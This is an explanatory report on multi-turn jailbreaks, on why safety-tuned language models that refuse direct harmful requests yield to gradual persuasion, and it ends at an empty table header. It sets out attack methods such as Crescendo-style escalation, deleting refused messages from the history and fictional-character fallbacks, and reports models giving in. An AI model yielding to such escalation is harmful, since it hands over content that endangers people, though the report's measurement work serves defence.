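# Why safety-tuned language models that refuse harmful requests can still yield to gradual persuasion

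## What safety tuning is and what gradual persuasion means

Safety tuning trains a language model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers and outside testers mostly check the result with direct requests, which state a harmful goal openly in one message with no earlier conversation. Many models that refuse a direct request comply when a user works towards the same goal over many turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. This report calls such attempts gradual persuasion. Security researchers call any attempt to get past a model's refusals an attack or a jailbreak, and they study gradual persuasion under the name multi-turn jailbreak.

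### How a model writes each reply

A language model in a chat continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), although the chat looks like an exchange between two parties who both remember it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains how software turns a conversation into such a sequence. The software joins the messages in order, adds markers that show who wrote each one, and usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then generates its reply by continuing the sequence.

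The model itself keeps nothing of the conversation between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation with each new message, though with a newer option Anthropic stores it for a few minutes so that developers don't have to resend it. Developers may also write the earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using the model's replies.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, put this into a formula. If *q*ₜ is the user's message at turn *t* and *r*ₜ the reply, then

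*r*ₜ = M(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁)

where M is the model and *H*ₜ₋₁ is the history, meaning all the messages and replies before turn *t*. After each turn the new message and the new reply join the history. So the same message can draw different replies after different histories, and some of the text that shapes the next reply is text the model wrote.

Gradual persuasion can make a model much more likely to comply. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) measured this in Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on the mild task of writing a paragraph containing a swear word. The conversation began with two general questions about the subject, and the last message referred to the model's own answer without naming the word. The chance of compliance was 99.9 percent. It was 17.3 percent without the first question, and below 1 percent when both questions were kept but the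 last message described the word outright. These figures cover only one task and are based on the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I" (as in "I cannot"), so they don't measure how often the model finished the paragraph.

Conversation history may also help a model keep refusing, because its earlier refusals are part of the text it processes. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) calls this refusal inertia. When the attacker had up to eight attempts on the model DeepSeek-Chat, each in a new conversation without the earlier refusals, it succeeded in 96 percent of 50 cases. This is weak evidence for inertia, since success was also high in the comparison groups, but the idea matters for the design of attacks.

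### How training teaches refusal

Fine-tuning on examples is the simpler method. Developers collect requests, pair each with the reply they want, and train the model to predict that reply token by token. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such set of about 5,000 harmful instructions, each with a refusal. With enough of these examples, a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a harmful request.

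Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that a common version, direct preference optimization, learns from the pairs themselves and needs no separate model to score replies during training. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model being trained answers each harmful prompt three times, and if it refuses on one try and complies on another, those two answers form a pair. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a second model scores several candidate replies for safety from 1 to 5, and the best and worst form a pair if the best scores above 3 and leads by at least a point.

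This training greatly reduces unsafe answers to direct requests. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tracked OLMo 3, an open model family with public versions from each stage of training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, at least, fine-tuning on examples sharply reduced unsafe answers, and later stages reversed part of that reduction. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the model gave unsafe answers to 39.0 percent after pretraining and 3.0 percent after fine-tuning. The preference stage then raised the rate, which was 3.9 percent in the final instruction-following version. On a second test set, AILuminate, the rates were 35.4 percent after pretraining, 4.8 percent after fine-tuning and 9.8 percent in the final version.

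Training a model on too many refusals produces over-refusal, in which the model turns down harmless requests. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on a new training method, lists over-refusal among the usual drawbacks of safety tuning. To avoid a related problem, *How I Aligned Your Model* mixes general instructions with its safety data, which would otherwise pair short task requests almost only with refusals.

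The examples above each consist of one request and one reply. Even *TRACE*, which tests its method against multi-turn attacks, trains on single-turn pairs. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) regard single-turn training as the general practice and think it doesn't match real use. In their tests, safe replies became rarer as conversations went on. Some researchers do train on whole conversations, but a model trained only on single exchanges has not been trained to refuse late in a long conversation.

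### Open pressure and concealed escalation

Gradual persuasion takes two forms, and a harmless invented case shows both.

In open pressure, the user states a goal, the model refuses, and the user tries again with new arguments or framings. For example, a pupil asks an assistant to write a note in his mother's name excusing him from swimming. The assistant declines because the note would be a forgery, and offers to help him write to the teacher himself. He replies that his mother would agree but is busy, and the assistant declines again. He says that everyone in his class does it, and then that the others will laugh at him and he just wants a sample to look at. The assistant then writes the note and signs it with his mother's name. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested sixty models in everyday scenes of this kind, each with four user messages fixed in advance, and recorded whether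 the model kept its position or gave it up.

In concealed escalation, each message looks acceptable and the harmful goal appears only gradually. Suppose a second pupil wants the same forged note but never asks for it directly. He asks what schools expect an absence note to contain, then for a template with blanks, then for a version about swimming and a bad cold, and then for a warmer tone, the way a parent would write. Finally, he supplies two names for the blanks and gets his forged note. The assistant never refuses, because any of these messages could have come from a parent.

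The model ends up complying in both conversations, but it fails differently in each. Under open pressure, it refuses first, which is evidence that it distinguished the harmful request from harmless ones before it complied. Under concealed escalation, it may never make that distinction.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for direct evidence of this inside two versions of Llama 3 8B. They trained small classifiers on single-turn exchanges to tell harmful from harmless ones by the model's internal activity, and the classifiers were right more than 99 percent of the time on new single-turn examples. Then they took the final, harmful reply from each of five escalating conversations. The model's activity over that reply was closer to the harmful examples when the reply followed a direct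 request for the conversation's goal, but closer to the harmless ones when the same reply followed the full conversation. Five conversations is a small sample, and a classifier trained on single exchanges might misclassify long ones. Still, the result fits the models' behavior, since they refused the direct requests but complied at the end of the conversations.

A safeguard that reads one message at a time has a fair chance against open pressure, because the goal is visible, but almost none against a user who conceals the goal. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 multi-turn methods, makes this point in terms of observation scope: some harmful aims become visible only to a monitor that sees the full conversation, and others only to one that can link several conversations. The review also makes a related distinction between attacks that build up a context by escalation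 and attacks that keep the target fixed and revise the strategy, though one method can belong to both categories. Real conversations also mix open pressure and concealment, since a user whose concealed approach is refused can start to argue.

### Measuring the gap

To say that gradual persuasion weakens a model's refusals is to compare two rates. The gap is the model's compliance under gradual persuasion minus its compliance with a direct request for the same goals:

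gap = compliance under gradual persuasion − compliance with direct requests

Each rate is an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which a judge, either a person or another model, marks the model as having complied. The difference between the two rates is meaningful only if both are measured with the same model, goals and judge, and with comparable query budgets. A query budget is the number of turns, retries and restarts a tester may use for each goal.

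The definition should include the budget, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tester has 200 harmful goals. She sends each one once as a direct request, and the model complies with 8 of them, or 4 percent. Then she holds a conversation of up to ten turns about each goal, and the model complies with 70, or 35 percent. Some of this 31-point gap may come from the larger budget, since she had up to ten messages per goal in the conversations and only one in the direct requests. If she had sent each direct request ten times, in ten new conversations, and each try had an independent 4 percent chance of success, at least one try would have succeeded for 1 − 0.96¹⁰ of the goals, or about 34 percent, which would nearly close the gap. In practice the tries are not independent, because a model that has refused a goal nine times will probably refuse it a tenth. If ten direct tries succeeded for 24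 goals, or 12 percent, the tester should report the 23-point gap at equal budgets.

Published results vary as much as this invented one. Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks, first with the generous budgets of the original papers and then with at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. Under the tighter limits, the success rate of the ActorBreaker attack against GPT-4o fell from 64.8 to 30.8 percent. Changing the judge had an even larger effect in some cases. The Foot-In-The-Door attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8 percent according to its own judge and 17.6 percent when three judges had to agree.

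*MultiBreak* (2026) compares how often single-turn and multi-turn attacks succeed on the same harmful goals, and finds that longer conversations expose more weaknesses. This is close to measuring the gap between refusing a direct request and yielding to gradual persuasion. However, its single-turn prompts come from a program built to get past refusals, so the comparison shows what conversation adds to prompts already designed to evade refusal, rather than to direct requests.

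### From single prompts to Crescendo

Early research on jailbreaks focused on single messages. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) divides the early methods into programs that search for a string of characters that defeats the refusal when added to a request, and hand-made templates such as fictional scenarios. Researchers judged each query independently of any history. A method called PAIR is closer to a conversation, though it still produces a single prompt. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes how an attacking model rewrites its prompt after seeing the target's response and succeeds in about twenty queries.

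In their paper on Crescendo, posted in April 2024, Russinovich and colleagues observed that all benchmarks of the time covered only single-turn jailbreaks. Multi-turn attacks already existed, and the paper compares Crescendo with two others. Crescendo was new because the user's messages contain nothing openly harmful and rely on the model's own words.

The conversation opens with a general, innocent question on a subject near the goal. Each later message asks for something slightly closer, and refers to what the model has just written instead of describing the goal directly. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025), a later account for general readers, compares this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. If the model refuses, the user deletes the refused message and tries another wording.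 The refusal is then missing from the history the model reads, so any steadying effect it might have had is lost.

The researchers also automated the method. In their program, GPT-4 writes each message using the target's last reply, a summary of the earlier replies and a judge's assessment of progress. A second judge checks the first, which sometimes labeled a reply a failure because it broke safety rules, even after finding that it fulfilled the task. Each run allowed ten rounds and up to ten rewordings after refusals, and each task got ten runs. Over 50 harmful tasks, the average success rate was 56.2 percent on GPT-4 and 82.6 percent on Gemini Pro. The share of tasks with at least one successful run was 98 percent on GPT-4 and 100 percent on Gemini Pro, again because a larger query budget gives more chances to succeed.

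The program became part of PyRIT, Microsoft's open toolkit for testing models, and Crescendo is now a standard test of both models and defences. Newer models resist it better, though not completely. Zhang and colleagues gave five attacks the same small budget and counted a success only when three judges agreed. Crescendo was the strongest attack on three of the four models. It succeeded on 67.3 percent of harmful goals with GPT-4o and 18.3 percent with GPT-5, where X-Teaming, another multi-turn attack, succeeded on 25.2 percent.

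## How refusals hold up when the user keeps pressing

Some of the earlier evidence on how refusals hold up over many turns comes from red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected conversations in which human testers attacked models over several turns. According to *MultiBreak*, the collection holds 537 conversations of 2 to 34 turns, with 406 distinct harmful goals. *MultiBreak* also replayed the testers' messages to newer models. On GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025, 40 percent of the conversations succeeded according to one automatic judge and 70 percent according to another. Replayed messages can't adapt to the new model's answers, so the original testers might have succeeded more often if they had attacked it live.

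Human testing is slow, so newer studies often use a second language model to play the user. This makes it cheap to test how a model responds to repeated pressing. A study described below ran 682 five-turn conversations for about $105.

### How far refusals erode in a long conversation

In September 2026, Salmani and Lewis reported tests that followed conversations for much longer than most tests do. They tested three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Llama-3.2-3B from Meta and Gemma-4-26B from Google. The two harmful goals were to obtain specialized medical advice, such as dosing, that should come from a clinician, and to obtain dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user, so neither side was more capable, and it was instructed to keep pursuing the goal. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 4,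 labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

The researchers measure a conversation's length by depth, which counts individual messages. The opening request is at depth 0, the first reply at depth 1, and the user's next message at depth 2, so the model's replies always have odd numbers. A conversation of depth 11 therefore has six turns, each made up of a user message and a reply, and one of depth 101 has 51.

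For the short conversations, the researchers built complete trees. The model gave two replies to the opening request, the user copy gave two answers to each reply, and both sides kept branching until each tree had 2,048 final replies. They built ten trees for each model and goal. A complete tree of depth 101 would be impossibly large, so for the long conversations they sampled single paths, 2,500 for each model and goal. The share of safe replies fell in all six combinations:

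| Model | Goal | First reply | Sixth reply (depth 11) | 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On the weapons goal, all three models would have scored perfectly on a test with direct requests. By the sixth reply, between 39 and 48 percent of their answers were unsafe. The share of unsafe answers began to rise around the second reply and then rose more gradually.

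These figures are shares of replies, whereas an attack success rate is the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply. The researchers kept each conversation going after the first unsafe reply, and a model that has given in once may keep giving in for many turns. The attack success rate would be at least as high as the share of conversations that end with an unsafe reply, which for Gemma on the medical goal is 85 percent of the long conversations.

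The replies became less safe even as the user's messages became milder. After a depth of 30 to 40, Llama Guard rated about half or more of the user's messages safe for much of the remaining conversation, yet the share of safe replies kept falling. More openly harmful requests therefore can't fully explain the decline. Earlier concessions, which stay in the conversation history, may contribute, but some of the milder messages may also have pursued the user's goal indirectly, as in concealed escalation. Salmani and Lewis don't claim to have separated these causes or to have shown that length alone weakens refusals.

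Two prompts are also too few to show how common the decline is across harmful requests. The starting rates are imprecise too, because each tree has only two first replies. Ten trees contain 20, so Gemma's 85 percent would be 17 replies. There are far more final replies, but many share most of their history, so they are not independent tests. The researchers withhold the prompts and full conversations to limit misuse, so outsiders can't see how the user copy argued.

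All the results also depend on one automatic classifier. MultiBreak compared an earlier version of Llama Guard with human ratings. Of the replies that people considered harmless, the classifier marked 60 percent as unsafe for a small DeepSeek model and 2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. A constant error of this kind couldn't produce a fall from 100 percent, because it would lower the score of the first replies too. But the error could grow if the classifier becomes stricter as hostile messages accumulate, a possibility that Salmani and Lewis raise themselves.

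### Five turns between leading models

The models in that experiment are small, with 3 to 26 billion parameters. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested three much more capable models in May 2026: Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, Grok 4.20 from xAI and Qwen3.5-397B from Alibaba. Each model played the user in conversations with the other two and with a copy of itself, for a total of nine pairings.

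The user wanted a persuasive essay against a well-established conclusion, on one of six topics: creationism, a flat Earth, denial of human-caused climate change, the claim that vaccines are unsafe, the claim that racial groups differ in innate intelligence, and Holocaust denial. The main part of the study has 540 conversations, ten for each combination of pairing and topic.

The model playing the user received the claim, the side to argue and a plan for five turns, and wrote its own messages. The plan was to request the essay in the first turn, give a new argument in each of the next three, and request a final version in the last. Qwen3.5-397B then judged each conversation. It counted a success if the target had written a one-sided essay at any turn, even if the target later softened or retracted it.

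The targets wrote the essay in 155 of the 540 conversations, or 29 percent. The rates varied greatly between pairings:

| Target | Grok as user | Qwen as user | Opus as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 15% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5% | 28% | 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | 30% | 58% | 65% |

Opus was both the most successful user and the target that yielded most often. Against a copy of itself, it got the essay in all ten conversations on each of creationism, a flat Earth and climate change, but in only five of ten on vaccines, four on race and none on the Holocaust. These rates may be too low, because the provider's length limit cut off some of Opus's messages mid-sentence, and targets often responded as if the user were confused.

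Nogueira and colleagues write that the models refuse such essays when a user asks directly, but they ran no separate test with single messages. The closest substitute is the first turn, when the user asks openly and there is no history yet. By then, 6 percent of all conversations had already produced an essay, as had 17 percent of those with Opus as the target. On creationism the first-turn rate was 24 percent across the three targets. So Opus did not always refuse at first. It had written an essay in 51 percent of its conversations by the fifth turn, which gives

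gap ≈ 51 − 17 = 34 percentage points.

This estimate is rough because the user model could already add arguments to its first message and the two rates were measured with different query budgets.

Most of the yielding came early. The share of conversations with an essay rose from 6 percent after the first turn to 22 percent after the second and 26 percent after the third. The last two turns together added about 2 points. In the experiment by Salmani and Lewis, however, replies kept getting less safe for dozens of turns. The two results need not conflict, because Nogueira and colleagues count each conversation once, at its first essay, while Salmani and Lewis also count every unsafe reply after the first concession.

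### Fictional framing and disclaimers

Under the plan, if the target refused in the first two or three turns, the user model was also to recast the essay as the words of a fictional character who sincerely believes the claim. The target may therefore have complied because the arguments overcame its refusal, or because the user model had switched to a request that the target would have accepted from the start. A novelist might well want a speech by a character who believes in a flat Earth, and refusing to write one could be over-refusal.

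The design can't separate these explanations. That would have required one set of conversations without the fallback and another in which the first message already asked for the fictional speech. The differences between the user models fit the fiction explanation. Opus and Qwen reliably used the fallback and got essays in 41 and 34 percent of their conversations. Grok rarely used it, tended to get stuck in repeated refusals, and got essays in 12 percent, but that may be because it argues less well.

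As evidence of persuasion, Nogueira and colleagues cite arguments that the user models invented without instructions. In one conversation with Qwen, Opus remarked that other AI systems routinely handle the same request. In another, it argued that refusing to set out a position prevents readers from evaluating that position. Neither example shows that the argument worked. The message containing the first argument also asked for a scene from a novel, so it relied on fiction too. The second argument comes from the ten conversations between Opus and Qwen about race and intelligence, and Qwen wrote no essay in any of them.

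When Opus wrote essays against the evidence on climate change, it repeatedly added a disclaimer calling the text one-sided advocacy, and it kept the disclaimer even after the user had asked three or four times to remove it. In at least five conversations with a copy of itself, it told the user they could delete the disclaimer but that it would not supply a version without it. The judge still counted these essays as successes because their argument was entirely one-sided.

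Counting a text as compliance even when it carries a disclaimer makes sense if the danger is that somebody will copy and spread it, since the disclaimer is easy to delete. If the danger is that the person in the conversation will be misled, the disclaimer gives some of the protection a refusal would. Nogueira and colleagues accept that rates would be lower with a judge stricter about such framing, above all for creationism, a flat Earth and climate change, where disclaimers are common. The 65 percent for Opus against itself is therefore the rate at which it wrote one-sided text, with or without a fictional speaker or a warning. It probably overstates how often argument alone made the model give up a refusal.

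### Refusals that held

The target models wrote 53 essays in 90 conversations on creationism, 49 on a flat Earth and 31 on climate change, but only 11 on race, 10 on vaccines and 1 on Holocaust denial.

Some of this difference comes from the models playing the user, which sometimes don't make the harmful request. As the user, Qwen never asked for the Holocaust essay in its opening message, and it asked for the essay on race in only 13 of 30 conversations. Conversations without the request are weak evidence of whether the target would refuse it. Grok always made the request, and Opus made it in 83 percent of its conversations on the Holocaust. The results table shows no Holocaust essays in the 60 conversations with these two as users, which is better evidence that the refusals held. (The paper's discussion mentions three such essays, which doesn't match the table.) The table's only Holocaust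 essay came from a conversation with Qwen as the user and Grok as the target.

One model may yield on a topic that another refuses. Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, wrote the Holocaust essay in seven of ten conversations with Opus as the user, and it yielded 95 percent of the time on average across the six topics. Its age seems to matter more than its size. Within the newer Qwen3.5 family, the 4-billion-parameter version yielded at most 9 percentage points more often than the 397-billion-parameter version under pressure from the same user models. If other families behave similarly, the small size of the models in Salmani and Lewis's experiment is a less serious limitation than it seems.

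How often a model yields also depends on how capable the user is. When other models played the user against Qwen3.5-397B, the older Qwen2.5-7B got essays in 10 percent of its conversations, three sizes of Qwen3.5 got them in 27 to 28 percent, and Opus got them in 40 percent. A model that holds out against a weak automated user may therefore still yield to a stronger one or to a skilled person.

MultiBreak tested five models with 10,389 conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful goals in 26 categories. High-risk medical or financial advice, computer intrusion and phishing were among the categories where attacks succeeded most often, all at 79 percent or more on the first try. The lowest success rates, for categories such as manipulation, were still around 60 percent.

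The researchers trained models to write MultiBreak's attacks, tried the attacks on several targets, and kept the ones that worked, which makes high success rates likely. MultiBreak therefore shows that successful attacks exist for a very wide range of goals, but not how often an ordinary persistent user would succeed. Its user messages are also fixed in advance, so they can't be adapted to a refusal. As elsewhere, the measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. For one small DeepSeek model, it was 83 percent with Llama Guard as the judge and 27 percent with GPT-4o-mini.

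### How much models differ

Most of the models in MultiBreak and in the long conversations are small or open. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report that the technology company Cisco published in May 2026, compared 15 closed models, which users can reach only through a developer's service. The Cisco team sent each model 2,006 single prompts. It also made about 470 attacks per model in conversations where the attacker could adapt to the replies, for example by recasting a refused request, taking on a role or escalating as in Crescendo. The success rates for eight of the models show how widely the results varied:

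| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% | +54 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% | +55 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% | +19 points |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% | −35 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% | +22 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 24% | +19 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% | +9 points |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% | −26 points |

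The last column compares attacks spread over a conversation with single-prompt attacks, not with direct requests. Many of Cisco's single prompts use tricks such as impersonation or soft paraphrase, and the team chose them partly because they tend to succeed. The negative differences for Amazon's Nova models therefore mean that the single prompts worked better than conversation, not that the models refuse more firmly when a user presses them than when a user asks directly.

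The models with low starting rates are more informative. Single prompts succeeded against GPT-5.4 only 3 percent of the time, but multi-turn attacks succeeded a quarter of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate rose from 2 to 11 percent. The single prompts were designed to get past refusals, so a plain direct request would presumably succeed even less often, and the true gap for such models could be somewhat larger than the table shows.

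The multi-turn rates are also unusual because they measure the share of attacks that succeeded, rather than the share of conversations or goals, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. Cisco's percentages therefore can't safely be compared with those of Nogueira and colleagues. Comparisons within Cisco's own test are fairer, and they show that success depended far more on the model than on the tactic. Average success ranged only from 20 percent for Crescendo to 30 percent for role play, but for every tactic the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

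The choice of setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Grok 4.1 Fast yielded to 88 percent of the multi-turn attacks without reasoning, but to 43 percent with its reasoning mode on, which has it work through a problem before answering. In Cisco's report, the 88 percent covers all kinds of harm, but a July news article, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), puts it in a headline about biological weapons.

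Cisco's ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in the essay experiment. The five Claude models in Cisco's test were among the more resistant, with multi-turn rates of 11 to 16 percent, and a Grok model was the least resistant. In the essay experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 yielded most often and Grok 4.20 least often. The two studies tested different model versions, which may explain some of the reversal, but the difference in goals may matter more. A labeled essay for creationism is a much milder request than most of those in Cisco's test, and a developer could reasonably want its model to write one.

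In Cisco's test, the success rate also varied widely with the attacker's goal. Across all 15 models, 61 percent of attacks about murder succeeded, compared with 4 percent of attacks about bomb threats, though each figure is based on fewer than 80 attacks. A model's resistance on one set of goals is therefore a poor guide to its resistance on another.

### Developers' own tests and the newest models

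Developers also test their models over many turns before release and report the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's 2026 cards mainly compare each model with an earlier one, and they report little change. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated part of its multi-turn test suite and found the model's overall performance on harmful requests and related matters comparable to that of Sonnet 4.6. Cisco had found that 13 percent of multi-turn attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded, which may be a very rough guide to Sonnet 5.

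Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 behaves similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations. In some conversations about harm reduction, where the aim is to make a risky activity less dangerous, Opus 5 tended to give longer and more detailed replies than is desirable. On a new multi-turn test about elections, it gave fewer failed and borderline answers than Opus 4.8.

In results from September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. If a model becomes less resistant to direct requests while its resistance to persistence stays the same, the gap between the two failure rates shrinks even though the model is no safer, so interpreting the gap requires both rates.

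OpenAI also treats persistence as a separate problem. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers static jailbreaks in one part and multi-turn jailbreaks in another.

The two companies' latest flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were both released in November 2026. None of the independent studies above tested either one. The closest models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, are several releases older. Rates changed so much between generations of Qwen, and even between two settings of the same Grok model, that the older figures are no substitute for testing the new models.

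A model tested alone may also behave differently from the finished product. Cisco tested without the system prompts and content filters that products add. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests, both in single messages and over many turns. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A user who persuaded the underlying model to help with a dangerous biology question would still have to get past those safeguards, but the safeguards would not block an essay arguing that the Earth is flat.

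An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much a model's refusals can depend on its safeguards, although it covers refusals in general rather than persistence. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity group's tests of several variants of the model before release. An early variant with the separate biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests about evading screening, while the variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

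## Whether escalation, length or repeated attempts does the work

A high success rate over many turns doesn't show why the attack worked. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet*, human testers using multi-turn attacks succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against defenses that had held automated single-turn attacks to single-digit success rates. The attacks differed both in the number of turns and in whether a person or a program carried them out.

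Four explanations compete, and each makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Ordered escalation | The same messages work less well in another order |
| Length of the history | Any long conversation weakens refusals, whatever it contains |
| More attempts | Repeating the direct request equally often works just as well |
| Lenient scoring | Much of the success disappears under a stricter judge |

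More than one of them can be true of the same attack.

### Escalation against repetition

In their review of multi-turn methods, Li and colleagues compared escalation with repetition on 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench, a public test set. In the direct condition, the program stated each goal once. In the repetition condition, it reworded the request slightly after each refusal, up to ten times, without adding context. In the escalation condition, it used the Foot-In-The-Door attack, which starts with safe questions on a related topic and moves towards the goal. GPT-4o scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a goal counted as reached if any reply scored at least 4.

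| Target model | Direct request | Repetition | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

For GPT-4o, the gap splits into two parts:

71 − 12 = (18 − 12) + (71 − 18) = 6 + 53 percentage points.

On one model, repetition added 6 points and escalation another 53. On the other three, repetition added 2 to 4 points and escalation another 35 to 59. This is evidence against repeated attempts as the main cause. It is also evidence against length, since the conversations with repeated requests were about as long as the escalating ones.

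However, the two kinds of conversation also differ in whether the model's refusals stay in the conversation history. Repetition keeps them, whereas the Foot-In-The-Door program, like Crescendo, deletes refused messages. A cleaner comparison would either keep refusals in both conditions or delete them in both.

The program also makes extra attempts after a refusal, when it may insert an easier request and reword it until the model accepts. *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025), which introduced the method, reports an average of 16 messages per goal. When the researchers removed the steps that follow a refusal, escalation still often worked, but success fell from 98 to 59 percent on Llama-3-8B and from 92 to 75 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues limited every condition to ten turns, but that limit may not cover messages the program sends and then deletes.

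### Order and length

A second experiment by Li and colleagues kept the number of turns constant and changed the order of the questions. Each conversation contained preparatory questions labeled by harmfulness, followed by one of 50 openly harmful questions. The preparatory questions became steadily more harmful, stayed mild throughout, or came in random order.

| Target model | Rising order | Mild questions repeated | Random order |
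|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Rising order clearly beat both alternatives only on Llama-3, by 36 and 34 points. On Gemma it beat the mild questions by 24 points but random order by only 6, or three goals out of 50. Li and colleagues write that rising order was strongest on all seven models, but it tied with the mild questions on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral. They also say the gap was especially large on ChatGLM, but rising order beat the mild questions there by only 8 points, or four goals. Several of the weaker models complied almost every time, so a better order could raise their compliance only slightly.

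Length does not easily explain the Vicuna results. With the same number of turns, success was at least 96 percent after mild questions and at most 28 percent after questions in random order. Random order can put a very harmful question near the start, and refusing it might lead the model to keep refusing. But Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and random order worked every time on Mistral. They also did not test a long history on an unrelated subject, which would isolate the effect of length.

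They then spread the same total increase in harmfulness over four steps in seven different ways. An even rise did best on average, with 90 percent success at the end, while the other schedules reached 71 to 85 percent. Results varied much more on individual models, from 20 to 96 percent on Llama-3 and from 10 to 100 percent on Qwen2. None of these schedules ever became milder, yet the worst one did far worse on Qwen2 than random order had in the previous test. So a rising order doesn't guarantee success, and either the size of each step matters a great deal or results from 50 goals are unstable. Some instability is likely, because the even rise succeeded on 68 percent of goals with Llama-3, compared with 82 percent for rising order in the previous test.

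*Foot-In-The-Door* also separates content from length, by shortening the histories of 12-step attacks in two ways. One version kept only the last few steps, and the other kept the first few and then jumped to the final request. With the same number of messages, keeping the late steps worked much better. This suggests that the distance between the last accepted request and the goal matters more than the number of steps. But the late steps also included harmful replies from the model, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those replies from that of the requests.

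Some attacks don't need separate turns. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) disguised harmful requests with a word-substitution code and sent the same content both as one message and split across several. They labeled the results by hand and found that the single messages succeeded 21.0 percent of the time and the divided ones 24.1 percent. These averages are close, but some attacks succeeded in only one format. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7 percent of the successful attacks worked only when divided, and 8.3 percent worked only as a single message.

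*One-Shot is Enough* (2025) merged conversations by human attackers into single structured prompts. These succeeded 70.6 to 95.9 percent of the time, depending on the model and format, and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. A merged prompt keeps the framing of the original conversation, so it is not a direct request. But the result shows that some of the success credited to conversation comes from content that works just as well in one message.

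### Equal budgets and stricter judges

The experiments so far each relied on one way of scoring. Zhang and colleagues varied both the budget and the scoring for five attacks on 159 harmful goals. The generous budget allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model, and the small one ten. These are the success rates on GPT-4o, first with the judge assigned to each attack and then with three judges who had to agree:

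| Attack | Generous budget, one judge | Small budget, one judge | Generous budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
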